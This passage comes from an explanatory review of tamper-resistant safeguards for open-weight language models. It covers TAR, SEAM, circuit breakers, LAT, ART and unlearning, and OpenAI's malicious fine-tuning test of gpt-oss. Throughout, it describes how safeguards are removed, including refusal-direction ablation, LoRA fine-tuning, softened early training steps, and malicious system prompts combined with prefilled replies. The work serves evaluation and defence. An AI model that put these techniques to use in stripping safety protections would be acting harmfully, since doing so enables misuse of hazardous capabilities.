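The rescaled model therefore gives the same output as the original on every text. Fine-tuning affects the two models differently, however, because the gradient for each matrix depends on the size of the other. Suppose a model has two weights, its output is their product *ab*, and its loss is ½(*ab* − 2)². With *a* = *b* = 1, one gradient step with a learning rate of 0.01 changes both weights to 1.01 and the output from 1 to 1.02. With *a* = 8 and *b* = 1/8, the output is also 1, but a step with the same learning rate changes *b* from 0.125 to 0.205 and the output to 1.64.

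Rescaling doesn't change any output-based measure of what the released model knows, so a guarantee based on such a measure that an attack needs at least *N* steps must hold for every scaling, including the one that is fastest to fine-tune. Rosati and colleagues give an extreme example in which *N* can be no more than 1. A model outputs *aX*, where *X* is −1 or +1 and the correct answer is *X* itself. At *a* = 0 its output contains no information about the answer, yet a single gradient step of size 1 gives *a* = 1 and a perfect score. So a quick recovery doesn't prove that a model had the knowledge either, since here the attack taught it everything in one step. Deeb and Roger's test is less exposed to this problem because it uses independent facts. Unlike the cases in this example, they share no rule that the model could learn from one of them.

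Rosati and colleagues then took the unfiltered and strongly filtered models from O'Brien and colleagues, fine-tuned them on 1,173 WMDP-Bio questions, and tested them on the remaining 100. Each run lasted 293 updates, and the table gives averages over three runs.

| Model | *α* | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions | Median updates to first reach 60% in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
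| Unfiltered | 1 | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered | 1 | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered | 8 | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered | 1/24 | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

The last row supports their main claim. The model in that row was trained on the hazardous biology, and rescaling did not change its outputs, yet it took longer than the filtered model to reach 60%. Slow recovery under a given attack therefore doesn't prove that the knowledge is absent.

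Rosati and colleagues also draw the stronger conclusion that the resistance O'Brien and colleagues found comes from the scaling, and that filtering may have little or no effect of its own. The experiment doesn't establish this, mainly because they sped up learning in the filtered model but only slowed it down in the unfiltered one. By their own argument, each model should be judged at its fastest scaling. The unfiltered model might also learn faster at *α* = 8, and it would then regain its lead.

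The closely matching scores of 69.3% and 68.9% were also measured on the training questions. The held-out questions are a better test of recovered knowledge, and on those the rescaled model still trailed by 6.0 points, down from 14.7 before rescaling. With only 100 held-out questions, a single score has a margin of error of nearly 10 points. The three runs don't reduce this uncertainty much, because they used the same test questions and differed only in the order of the training data. The remaining gap could be due to chance, or it could be considerably larger than 6 points. The questions also came from the full benchmark, including the 405 that models can answer from the options alone. A filtered model that learned to pick the longest answer would score about 46% without learning any biology.

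The attack also differed from the one whose result it is meant to explain. It used 293 updates on test questions, whereas O'Brien and colleagues trained on scientific papers for 10,000 steps. Rosati and colleagues used plain gradient descent, for which their formula is exact, and caution that other optimisers need their own analysis. Many common optimisers adjust the step for each weight according to past gradients, which would change the effect of rescaling. They also didn't repeat the benign fine-tuning test, in which training on Wikipedia text left the filtered models' scores unchanged. Rescaling can alter how fast a model learns from that text, but the model still can't learn hazardous biology that the text doesn't contain.

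A smaller experiment gives better support for distrusting speed as a measure of knowledge. Rosati and colleagues trained BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, to recognise two categories of news, then made it unlearn them. Fine-tuning restored the ability in 252 steps on average, while a copy that had never been trained on these categories learned them in 75. Judged by speed, the copy that never had the ability would seem to know more. The comparison is imperfect because that copy also did badly on the categories the unlearned model had kept. In one run, however, rescaling the unlearned model by *α* = 32 cut its recovery from 280 steps to 25 without changing its outputs, so the model's knowledge can't explain that difference.

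Rescaling takes one pass over the query and key weights and needs no data, so anyone who can fine-tune a downloaded model can do it. An evaluator who reports how many steps a safeguard withstood should therefore try several scalings and optimisers on the model with and without the safeguard, and compare the fastest result for each version.

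## Defences trained against one attack and tested against the other

Developers who harden a model against tampering usually train it against one kind of attack. Testing the hardened model against the other kind gives evidence of whether the two attacks exploit the same weakness. If training against perturbed activations also made a model resist fine-tuning, the weakness would probably be shared. If it helped only against perturbed activations, the attacks would depend on different weaknesses. The test is informative only if the defence works against the attack it was trained on.

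### Training against perturbed activations

Latent adversarial training (LAT) attacks the model at every step of its training. An inner search looks for the small perturbation of the activations that does the most damage, and the developer then updates the weights so that the model behaves well in spite of it. The training seeks weights *θ* that minimise the average, over texts *x*, of

max<sub>‖*d*‖ ≤ *ε*</sub> *L*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*h*(*x*) + *d*)

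where *L*<sub>*θ*</sub> is low when the later layers turn the perturbed activation into the desired reply. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) applies this to failures that developers haven't found yet, since a perturbation can cause a failure without the prompt that would normally trigger it. In its experiments, LAT made models more robust to new classes of attack and to trojans, which are hidden triggers planted during training. It also reports cases in which robustness techniques made models less robust to unfamiliar failures. Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) developed a targeted version, which *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes as directing the perturbations at particular harmful behaviours.

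There is little mathematical reason to expect LAT to stop fine-tuning. Changing one layer's weights by Δ*W* shifts its output by Δ*Wx*. LAT covers that shift only if it stays within *ε* at the layer that was perturbed in training and the later weights stay the same. Fine-tuning usually changes many layers. If each of 32 layers shifts the residual stream by 0.1*ε* in the same direction, the total shift is 3.2*ε*, and the layers that LAT trained to handle a shift have changed too. The few measurements are consistent with this. In Che and colleagues' tests, tampering recovered 84% of the accuracy that RMU with LAT had removed, compared with 70% for RMU alone.

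Representation rerouting, or circuit breaking, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, doesn't simulate an attack. It trains the model until its activations on harmful text are roughly perpendicular to the original model's activations on the same text:

(*h*<sub>new</sub>·*h*<sub>old</sub>) / (‖*h*<sub>new</sub>‖ ‖*h*<sub>old</sub>‖) ≈ 0

A defence such as rerouting can block prompt attacks and still leave a model open to fine-tuning. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, ran five fine-tuning attacks on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with and without rerouting. Before fine-tuning, the rerouted model resisted a fixed set of prompt attacks from HarmBench. Afterwards, the same prompts succeeded more often against the rerouted model (84.8% on average) than against the model with only ordinary refusal training (72.5%). Rerouting also failed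 to protect unlearned models from tampering in the earlier benchmarks. Prompts recovered almost none of the lost accuracy, but tampering recovered about nine-tenths of it.

### Simulating fine-tuning during training

TAR, the method that Tamirisa and colleagues proposed, trains against fine-tuning directly. At each step the developer runs a short fine-tuning attack on a copy of the model, measures how unsafe the copy has become, and adjusts the original weights so that the next attack does less damage. The full loss is

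*λ*<sub>1</sub> · mean over attacks of *L*<sub>TR</sub>(attack(*θ*)) + *λ*<sub>2</sub> · *L*<sub>retain</sub>(*θ*)

attack(*θ*) is the weights after the simulated attack, *L*<sub>TR</sub> measures the remaining danger, and *L*<sub>retain</sub> penalises lost ability on harmless text. TAR calculates the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original weights, which avoids the differentiation through the whole attack that an exact gradient would require.

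The choice of *L*<sub>TR</sub> matters. An obvious option is to make the attacker's own loss as high as possible, but in the experiments this raised the loss only for the first few steps, and the simulated attacker soon recovered. For hazardous knowledge, TAR instead maximises the entropy of the attacked model's predictions,

−Σ<sub>*v*</sub> *p*(*v*) log *p*(*v*)

which is highest when the model considers every token *v* equally likely. This kept the loss high throughout the simulated attacks.

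Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which scores 70.5% on WMDP-Bio. They first applied an unlearning method that pushes activations on hazardous text towards random vectors. This alone lowered accuracy to 27.3%, but 26 fine-tuning attacks raised it to 61.6% on average. With TAR added, accuracy was 28.1% before the attacks and averaged 35.2% after them, so TAR's simulated attacks account for most of the resistance. Accuracy on unrelated MMLU subjects fell from 67.3% in the undefended model to 59.7% with unlearning alone and 54.7% with TAR. TAR helped less with refusals. The average attack success rate after fine-tuning was 63.9% in the paper's results table (61.7% in its text), compared with 72.5% for ordinary refusal training.

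TAR's protection depends on which attacks the developer simulates. An early version failed against attackers who trained the model on harmless text and then on hazardous text, with accuracy after these attacks averaging 58.7%. After Tamirisa and colleagues added a short attack of this kind to the training, average accuracy fell to 29.7%, even though the test attacks were much longer than the simulated one. Developers can use this method to repair weaknesses they find, but the result also suggests that an attack they haven't thought of may still work.

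### The dispute over TAR

In the abstract of the 2024 version of the TAR paper, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) wrote that attackers could not remove the safeguards even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning. They reduced this to hundreds of steps in the version for ICLR 2025. Between the two versions, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) repeated the tests on the published model, as described in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*.

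They ran three of the original attacks five times each, changing only the random seed, which determines the order of the training data. In the original results, two of these attacks had failed completely and the third had brought WMDP-Bio accuracy to about 45%. In the repeats, all three reached more than 60% at least once. Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed the variation and traced the earlier results to a software fault. A library had replaced their random seeds with a default one, so the tests used only data orders that had already been used in training. With the fault corrected, TAR's resistance was consistent for 500 steps but varied at 1,000.

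The first published TAR model was also weak against ordinary prompts. It scored near 25% on WMDP-Bio in the standard format, but above 45% when Qi and colleagues asked the same questions in the model's usual chat format and read the answers from its full replies. Tamirisa and colleagues traced this weakness to the data they had used to preserve general ability, which contained a significant amount of hazardous material. They cleaned the data and retrained the model. Qi and colleagues found that the new version no longer had the weakness but had become overly sensitive to harmless biology questions.

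They also examined why TAR works when it does. In the first few steps of some attacks, the gradients were extremely large and the loss jumped, and they suspect the resulting updates broke the model. When they made the early steps gentler, the jump largely disappeared and the attack recovered most of the lost accuracy in every run. Tamirisa and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because wherever TAR kept hazardous accuracy low after an attack, general accuracy was low too. Some of TAR's successes therefore left the attacker with a damaged model, which is still an obstacle for a careless attacker but doesn't mean the knowledge is gone. Fine-tuning on the harmless biology text that TAR was meant to preserve also brought back much of the hazardous accuracy.

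The way the results were averaged made TAR look more secure than it was. Both teams found that LoRA gets past it, but only 2 of the 28 attacks in the 2024 version used LoRA. If two attacks reach 65% and the other 26 stay at 25%, the average is

(2 × 65 + 26 × 25) / 28 ≈ 27.9%

which looks like near-perfect protection. An attacker would simply use LoRA. The conference version shows a similar spread on biology. Of its 26 attacks, 18 left accuracy at 30% or below, but six raised it above 50% and the strongest reached 68%, close to the undefended model's 70.5%.

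Like TAR, RepNoise gives results that depend on chance. It trains a model to turn its activations on harmful text into noise. *Representation Noising* (2024), the paper that describes it, acknowledges that the result depends heavily on the random seed and leaves averages over seeds out of its main results for that reason. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), RepNoise had harmfulness scores of 15.7, 44.4 and 36.9 on three seeds under the same attack, compared with 27.5, 24.6 and 24.6 for another method, BECON. RepNoise would rank as safer on the first seed alone, although its average is worse. Qi and colleagues also found that 100 harmless examples were enough to restore much of the harmful behaviour that RepNoise was supposed to remove.

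Longer training alone can defeat such defences. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) tests six defences with the data and training objective held fixed, and finds that they weaken as the number of updates grows. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so a defence can only increase the amount of data or fine-tuning an attack needs. On this view, a claim of resistance means little unless it specifies how much fine-tuning and which attacks the defence can withstand.

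### Direction removal against a gradient trap

SEAM, the method in *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025), lets the attacker train the model but tries to ensure that doing so ruins it. Let *g*<sub>h</sub> be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and *g*<sub>u</sub> the gradient of the loss on useful ones. SEAM trains the weights so that these point in opposite directions, by minimising

cos(*g*<sub>h</sub>, *g*<sub>u</sub>) = (*g*<sub>h</sub>·*g*<sub>u</sub>) / (‖*g*<sub>h</sub>‖ ‖*g*<sub>u</sub>‖)

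When an attacker takes a small step of size *η* to lower the harmful loss, the useful loss changes by about −*η* *g*<sub>h</sub>·*g*<sub>u</sub>, where *g*<sub>h</sub> and *g*<sub>u</sub> are the gradients of the harmful and useful losses. If the gradients have lengths 2 and 1, their cosine is −0.8 and *η* = 0.1, the useful loss rises by about −0.1 × 2 × 1 × (−0.8) = 0.16, so the model gets worse at useful tasks. A few steps might do too little damage, so SEAM also raises the starting loss on harmful answers, which forces the attacker to take more steps.

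This trap works only on an attacker who follows the gradient. Direction removal averages activations and edits the weights once, so it never takes the steps that would damage the model. Kuo and colleagues tested direction removal on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct defended with SEAM. The share of HarmBench requests that got a harmful answer rose from 1% to 93%, compared with 7% to 97% for the undefended model, so SEAM offered almost no protection. The defended model didn't collapse either, as its MMLU score fell only from 63.0% to 61.5% after a single edit chosen in advance.

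The 93% counts a request as answered if any of up to 96 versions of the attack succeeded, covering 32 layers at three strengths. If each version had an independent 1% chance of success, 96 attempts would reach about 62% by luck. Luck can't explain the whole result, because when Kuo and colleagues selected versions on separate requests, the best five reached 90%, while five attempts at 1% each would give about 5%. The single best version reached only 8% on HarmBench, but 84% on AdvBench, another set of harmful requests. The attack therefore works with a few attempts, but not always with one.

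For TAR, the same study reports a 33% success rate for direction removal on HarmBench in its main results but 77% in its analysis of attack budgets, for what should be the same search. The TAR model answered 29% of those requests before any attack, so the lower figure would mean the attack hardly worked. TAR's MMLU score was 47.4%, compared with 68.0% for the undefended model, which makes it hard to tell resistance from lost ability.

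*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 ICML workshop study, supports the general finding with results from three other models. It tested Qwen3.5-9B, a 1.7-billion-parameter model whose developers built safety into pretraining, and Llama-3.2-1B with a self-destructive safeguard. One attack removed refusals from the models' internal representations. The other combined a malicious system prompt with a prefilled start to the reply. Neither attack involves training, and the study reports that harmful responses rose substantially. Only the Llama model had a safeguard designed against harmful fine-tuning, so the study adds just one small model to the evidence on such defences. It recommends testing prompts, representations and weights before releasing a model.

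### Training against direction removal

Kuo and colleagues also tried the reverse, a defence against direction removal called abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). At each training step, ART calculates a refusal direction for every layer and finds the layer where removing it makes harmful answers most likely. It then changes the weights to make those answers less likely when that direction is removed, while training the model to keep refusing when it is not.

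ART was tested alone and combined with SEAM or TAR. The table shows the share of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers that were harmful on BeaverTails, a third set of requests.

| Safeguard | After fine-tuning | After direction removal |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
| SEAM with ART | 73.6% | 78.0% |
| TAR with ART | 43.0% | 67.0% |

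ART, which was trained against direction removal, reduced that attack's success by 34 points but had no effect on fine-tuning. This is the clearest evidence in the study that the two attacks exploit different weaknesses. TAR reduced the success of fine-tuning by 26 points and of direction removal by 16, which suggests that the weaknesses also overlap.

The SEAM result is less informative because SEAM hardly reduced fine-tuning success in this experiment, so its failure against direction removal can't show that the attacks differ. Kuo and colleagues trained SEAM on the data originally used for TAR, and it might do better with its own training data. The TAR figures also need caution, since the study's main results give 26% for direction removal on BeaverTails, while this table gives 83%.

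According to the abstract, ART gives a benefit of 10 to 20 points. Adding it to SEAM or TAR reduced the success of direction removal by 16 to 21 points on Llama and on Gemma 3 1B. Even in the best result in the table, about two-thirds of the requests still got a harmful answer. Adding ART to the plain Gemma model also raised its refusal rate on harmless requests from zero to 11%. The researchers trained and tested ART against removal at one layer at a time, so the results don't show how well it would work against an attacker who removes several directions together.

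### Unlearning built to resist relearning

Some newer unlearning methods try to resist fine-tuning without simulating it. The strongest versions tested by Xiao and colleagues keep the dominant directions of the activations out of both the unlearning loss (MCU) and the gradients (CIR). In their measurements, fine-tuning often reversed more than 90% of the change along those directions. The separate contributions of MCU and CIR are visible in the share of lost accuracy that fine-tuning recovered on cybersecurity questions, calculated here from their published scores:

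| Technique added | RMU | MLP Breaking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 94% |
| MCU | 87% | 82% |
| CIR | 76% | 45% |
| MCU and CIR | 45% | 18% |

MCU helped little on its own but much more when combined with CIR. Restricting the loss is evidently not enough to keep the weight updates away from the dominant directions, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their formula doesn't guarantee this. The benefit also varies by subject, and on biology questions CIR alone reduced the share recovered from RMU only from 62% to 55%.

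The main results include only fine-tuning attacks, so it is unknown whether this resistance extends to attacks that change activations. The two versions may differ there, because RMU with MCU keeps the single fixed target vector that probably made ordinary RMU so vulnerable to direction removal, while MLP Breaking pushes each output away from its own original value and so leaves no single direction to remove.

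## Tests of released models and modified copies in circulation

Most of the experiments so far used small models or versions that researchers had prepared for the purpose. The main published tampering test of a widely used model is OpenAI's test of gpt-oss-120b before its release in August 2025. It involved far more training than the attacks described earlier, because OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous an attacker could make the model.

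### OpenAI's fine-tuning of gpt-oss

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested whether malicious fine-tuning could bring the model to what OpenAI calls High capability. In biology, a model at that level makes novices meaningfully more able to create known biological threats. The tests covered biology and cybersecurity but left out self-improvement, the third area OpenAI tracks, because the model was too far from High capability there for some extra fine-tuning to matter.

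Wallace and colleagues used reinforcement learning to simulate an attacker who has technical skill, good training infrastructure, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but can't train a comparable model from scratch. They made one version by rewarding compliance with harmful requests. This brought refusals close to 0% and could leave general ability intact. They trained a biology version on compliance, specialist data and web browsing. For the cybersecurity version, they used 264 practice puzzles in which the model has to break into a system to find a hidden string.

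They compared the results with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below High capability. The table shows the biology version's results.

| Biology test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers about biological threats | Lower | No clear difference |
| Obscure practical knowledge | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 |
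| Errors in published lab protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | Lower | Significantly higher |

On the long-answer test, the released model scored zero because it refused every question. After training, it beat the human expert baseline of about 20%. A developer who tested only the released version would have learned nothing about how well the model could answer. On the test of finding errors in published protocols, the trained model still scored below the experts, even though its training included practice at that task.

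Wallace and colleagues bypassed the competing open-weight models' refusals with prompts and didn't fine-tune those models. They therefore probably underestimated what attackers could already do with them and overestimated how much gpt-oss added to the risk.

Training made little difference in cybersecurity. The original model never refused the test tasks, and the browser rarely helped. The slight rise in scores on the hardest puzzles was within the margin of error, and no version beat o3. In simulated computer networks, no model completed any task without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management, trouble with tools and giving up too early.

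According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability in either area. OpenAI then published the weights.

### How a worst-case test differs from a few-step attack

Few-step attacks measure how little it takes to undo a safeguard. A worst-case test instead aims at the highest capability an attacker could reach, and it can only approach that from below:

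best score found ≤ best score any attacker could reach

A score above the danger threshold would be conclusive, but a score below it is reassuring only if the testers tried hard enough to raise it. In cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues also tried training the model on successful solutions and letting it choose among several possible next steps, but no method added more than four percentage points. In biology, taking a majority vote among many answers didn't help.

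Wallace and colleagues also list what they didn't try, including more elaborate tools and further pretraining on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. OpenAI had also roughly halved several biology datasets. To see whether this mattered, they compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not halved. The two models did about equally well on biology, and Wallace and colleagues suggest that an attacker may gain little from quickly adding such data back. But halving a dataset is much milder than the filtering that O'Brien and colleagues found effective, and the comparison gives little evidence about documents that gpt-oss never saw.

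Because the paper reports results for the version trained only to comply, the gain from training can be split in two:

total gain = (score without refusals − released score) + (score after specialist training − score without refusals)

Suppose a released model scores 0, the compliant version 40 and the specialist version 45. Then the released model could already have scored 40 of the 45 points if it hadn't refused. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to lost refusals and the browser, so the training seems to have mainly elicited what the model knew or helped it look things up. Facts the model finds online aren't in its weights, but the specialist version's gain over the compliant one doesn't separate them from facts learned in training.

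The paper describes no attack on activations. Direction removal would probably have added little to the capability scores, since refusals had already almost disappeared.

### The outside review

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review the method: METR and SecureBio, two non-profits that test AI models, and the researcher Daniel Kang. They saw a draft of the paper, details of the training data, and results from o4-mini, which OpenAI had fine-tuned in the same way. According to METR (2025), OpenAI wanted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release it. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. METR removed a reference to an unpublished draft at OpenAI's request, but says its conclusions didn't change.

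The review improved the tests. METR identified the protocol test as especially important, and OpenAI replaced a version of it that had overestimated performance, then reran all the models. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, 17 of them from METR, and OpenAI acted on 11. OpenAI counts nine of METR's recommendations as adopted, while METR counts eight in its own table.

METR asked OpenAI which expert scores a model would have to beat to count as High capability. OpenAI first replied that it makes a holistic judgement, and later that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance. It didn't share the thresholds or the reasons for them. This matters because o3, the model that the fine-tuned gpt-oss was compared with, had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology evaluations. Outsiders can see that the fine-tuned gpt-oss mostly scored below o3, but not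 how close either model is to the High threshold.

### What other developers report

Casper and colleagues know of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer has reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. They read the documentation of ten language model families released in 2025, the most downloaded family from each of the ten leading organisations on the model-hosting site Hugging Face. Six of the ten developers mentioned filtering or selecting training data for safety. None mentioned training the model to resist tampering, and only OpenAI reported any tampering tests. The documentation of several popular image and video models didn't mention such tests.

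The survey measures only what developers publish, and Casper and colleagues point out that a company may test its model without publishing the results. They chose the models in October 2025, so the survey doesn't cover later releases.

Z.AI, a Chinese developer, later released GLM-5.3 in stages. It first gave vetted security partners access in controlled settings, then opened the model more widely as an online service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) presents this as an example of good practice, but Z.AI co-wrote the framework, so the judgement isn't independent. The framework's description of the release doesn't mention whether the evaluations included fine-tuning or changes to activations.

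### Copies without safeguards

Modified versions of open-weight models are easy to find. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of text models to disable their safeguards. They don't divide this figure by method, so we can't tell from it how common direction removal is. Wallace and colleagues cite examples of both methods, including Perplexity's R1-1776, which the company made by further training DeepSeek-R1, and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model whose uploader used abliteration (direction removal).

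Even a careful count of modified copies by method would depend heavily on what uploaders write, since the weights alone don't always show how someone made a copy. Working out which model descends from which is also hard. Casper and colleagues estimate that current methods would need millions of pairwise comparisons to map how the models on a site like Hugging Face are related, and these methods can't yet handle models made by merging several others.

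The number of copies is also a poor measure of harm. Many uploads may be near-duplicates or have hardly any users, and it's impossible to tell from a download whether the user is a criminal, a safety researcher or a novelist whose requests other models refused. But a single copy can be enough to cause harm, because a skilled team can strip the safeguards from a model and publish the result for people without that skill to run, as Tse and colleagues describe. Public counts may also miss copies that people share privately.

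Evidence of harm has to come from studying actual misuse. Some exists for images, where, according to Casper and colleagues, altered open-weight models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They also mention text models that people have fine-tuned for malicious tasks, but these models are clearer evidence of intent than of harm.

### What the 2026 recommendations ask for

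Tse and colleagues recommend that developers simulate tampering before release and consider malicious fine-tuning, weight edits and changes to activations. They also want auditors to have full access to the weights and internal states. But the only test they treat as a necessary step for an open-weight release is measuring worst-case capability under adversarial fine-tuning. They include steering in a longer list of threats to safeguards, along with pruning, merging and several others.

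Researchers and officials from 13 countries who met in Singapore in May 2026 also made worst-case testing before release a research priority. They said it should cover deliberate retraining for harm, but thought it was still unclear how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

Under the framework, the test results affect whether and how a developer should publish the weights. A full release is acceptable only if the risk stays low even for uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned versions. If the risk is tolerable only with extra measures, the developer should release the model in stages or restrict access. If the model crosses a red line, the developer should suspend the release. Tse and colleagues argue for a lower capability threshold for open-weight models than for closed ones, because a developer can't monitor or withdraw a published model.

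The worst behaviour found through simulated tampering is only a lower limit on how badly a model can behave, because an untried attack could draw out something worse. Some researchers claim that it gives an upper limit.

### Whether to require both attacks

Developers have a strong reason to run a fine-tuning test on models near the frontier, because the released model's refusals can hide nearly everything they need to measure, as happened when gpt-oss scored zero.

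Adding a latent-space test makes most sense when a developer claims that a safeguard will survive tampering. Kuo and colleagues defeated one such safeguard, SEAM, with direction removal. A developer who had tested a safeguard like SEAM only with fine-tuning could have released the model wrongly confident that the safeguard would survive tampering. Testing with direction removal also takes few extra resources.

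A second attack is less useful when a model has ordinary refusal training. Both attacks usually defeat such training, so the developer can assume that refusals will be removed. Measuring what the model can do without them requires only one successful removal method.

Cost is a stronger objection to requiring every developer to run the full worst-case test. Few can put millions of dollars and specialist biology data into attacking their own model. Tse and colleagues accept simplified evaluation for models well below the frontier, which add little to what attackers can already download. But both they and Wallace and colleagues recognise that if each developer compares a new model only with those already available, small steps can add up to a large increase in risk without any single release looking dangerous.

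A requirement could also encourage weak testing. Casper and colleagues note that the field has no standard procedure and doesn't yet know which attack settings are essential and which are redundant. A developer could run a latent-space attack with a single untuned configuration, as Hossain and colleagues did, and present a weak result as proof of safety. A rule that only names the two attacks would allow this. A useful rule would also require evidence that the chosen attack works, for example from running it on a comparable model with a known hidden capability.
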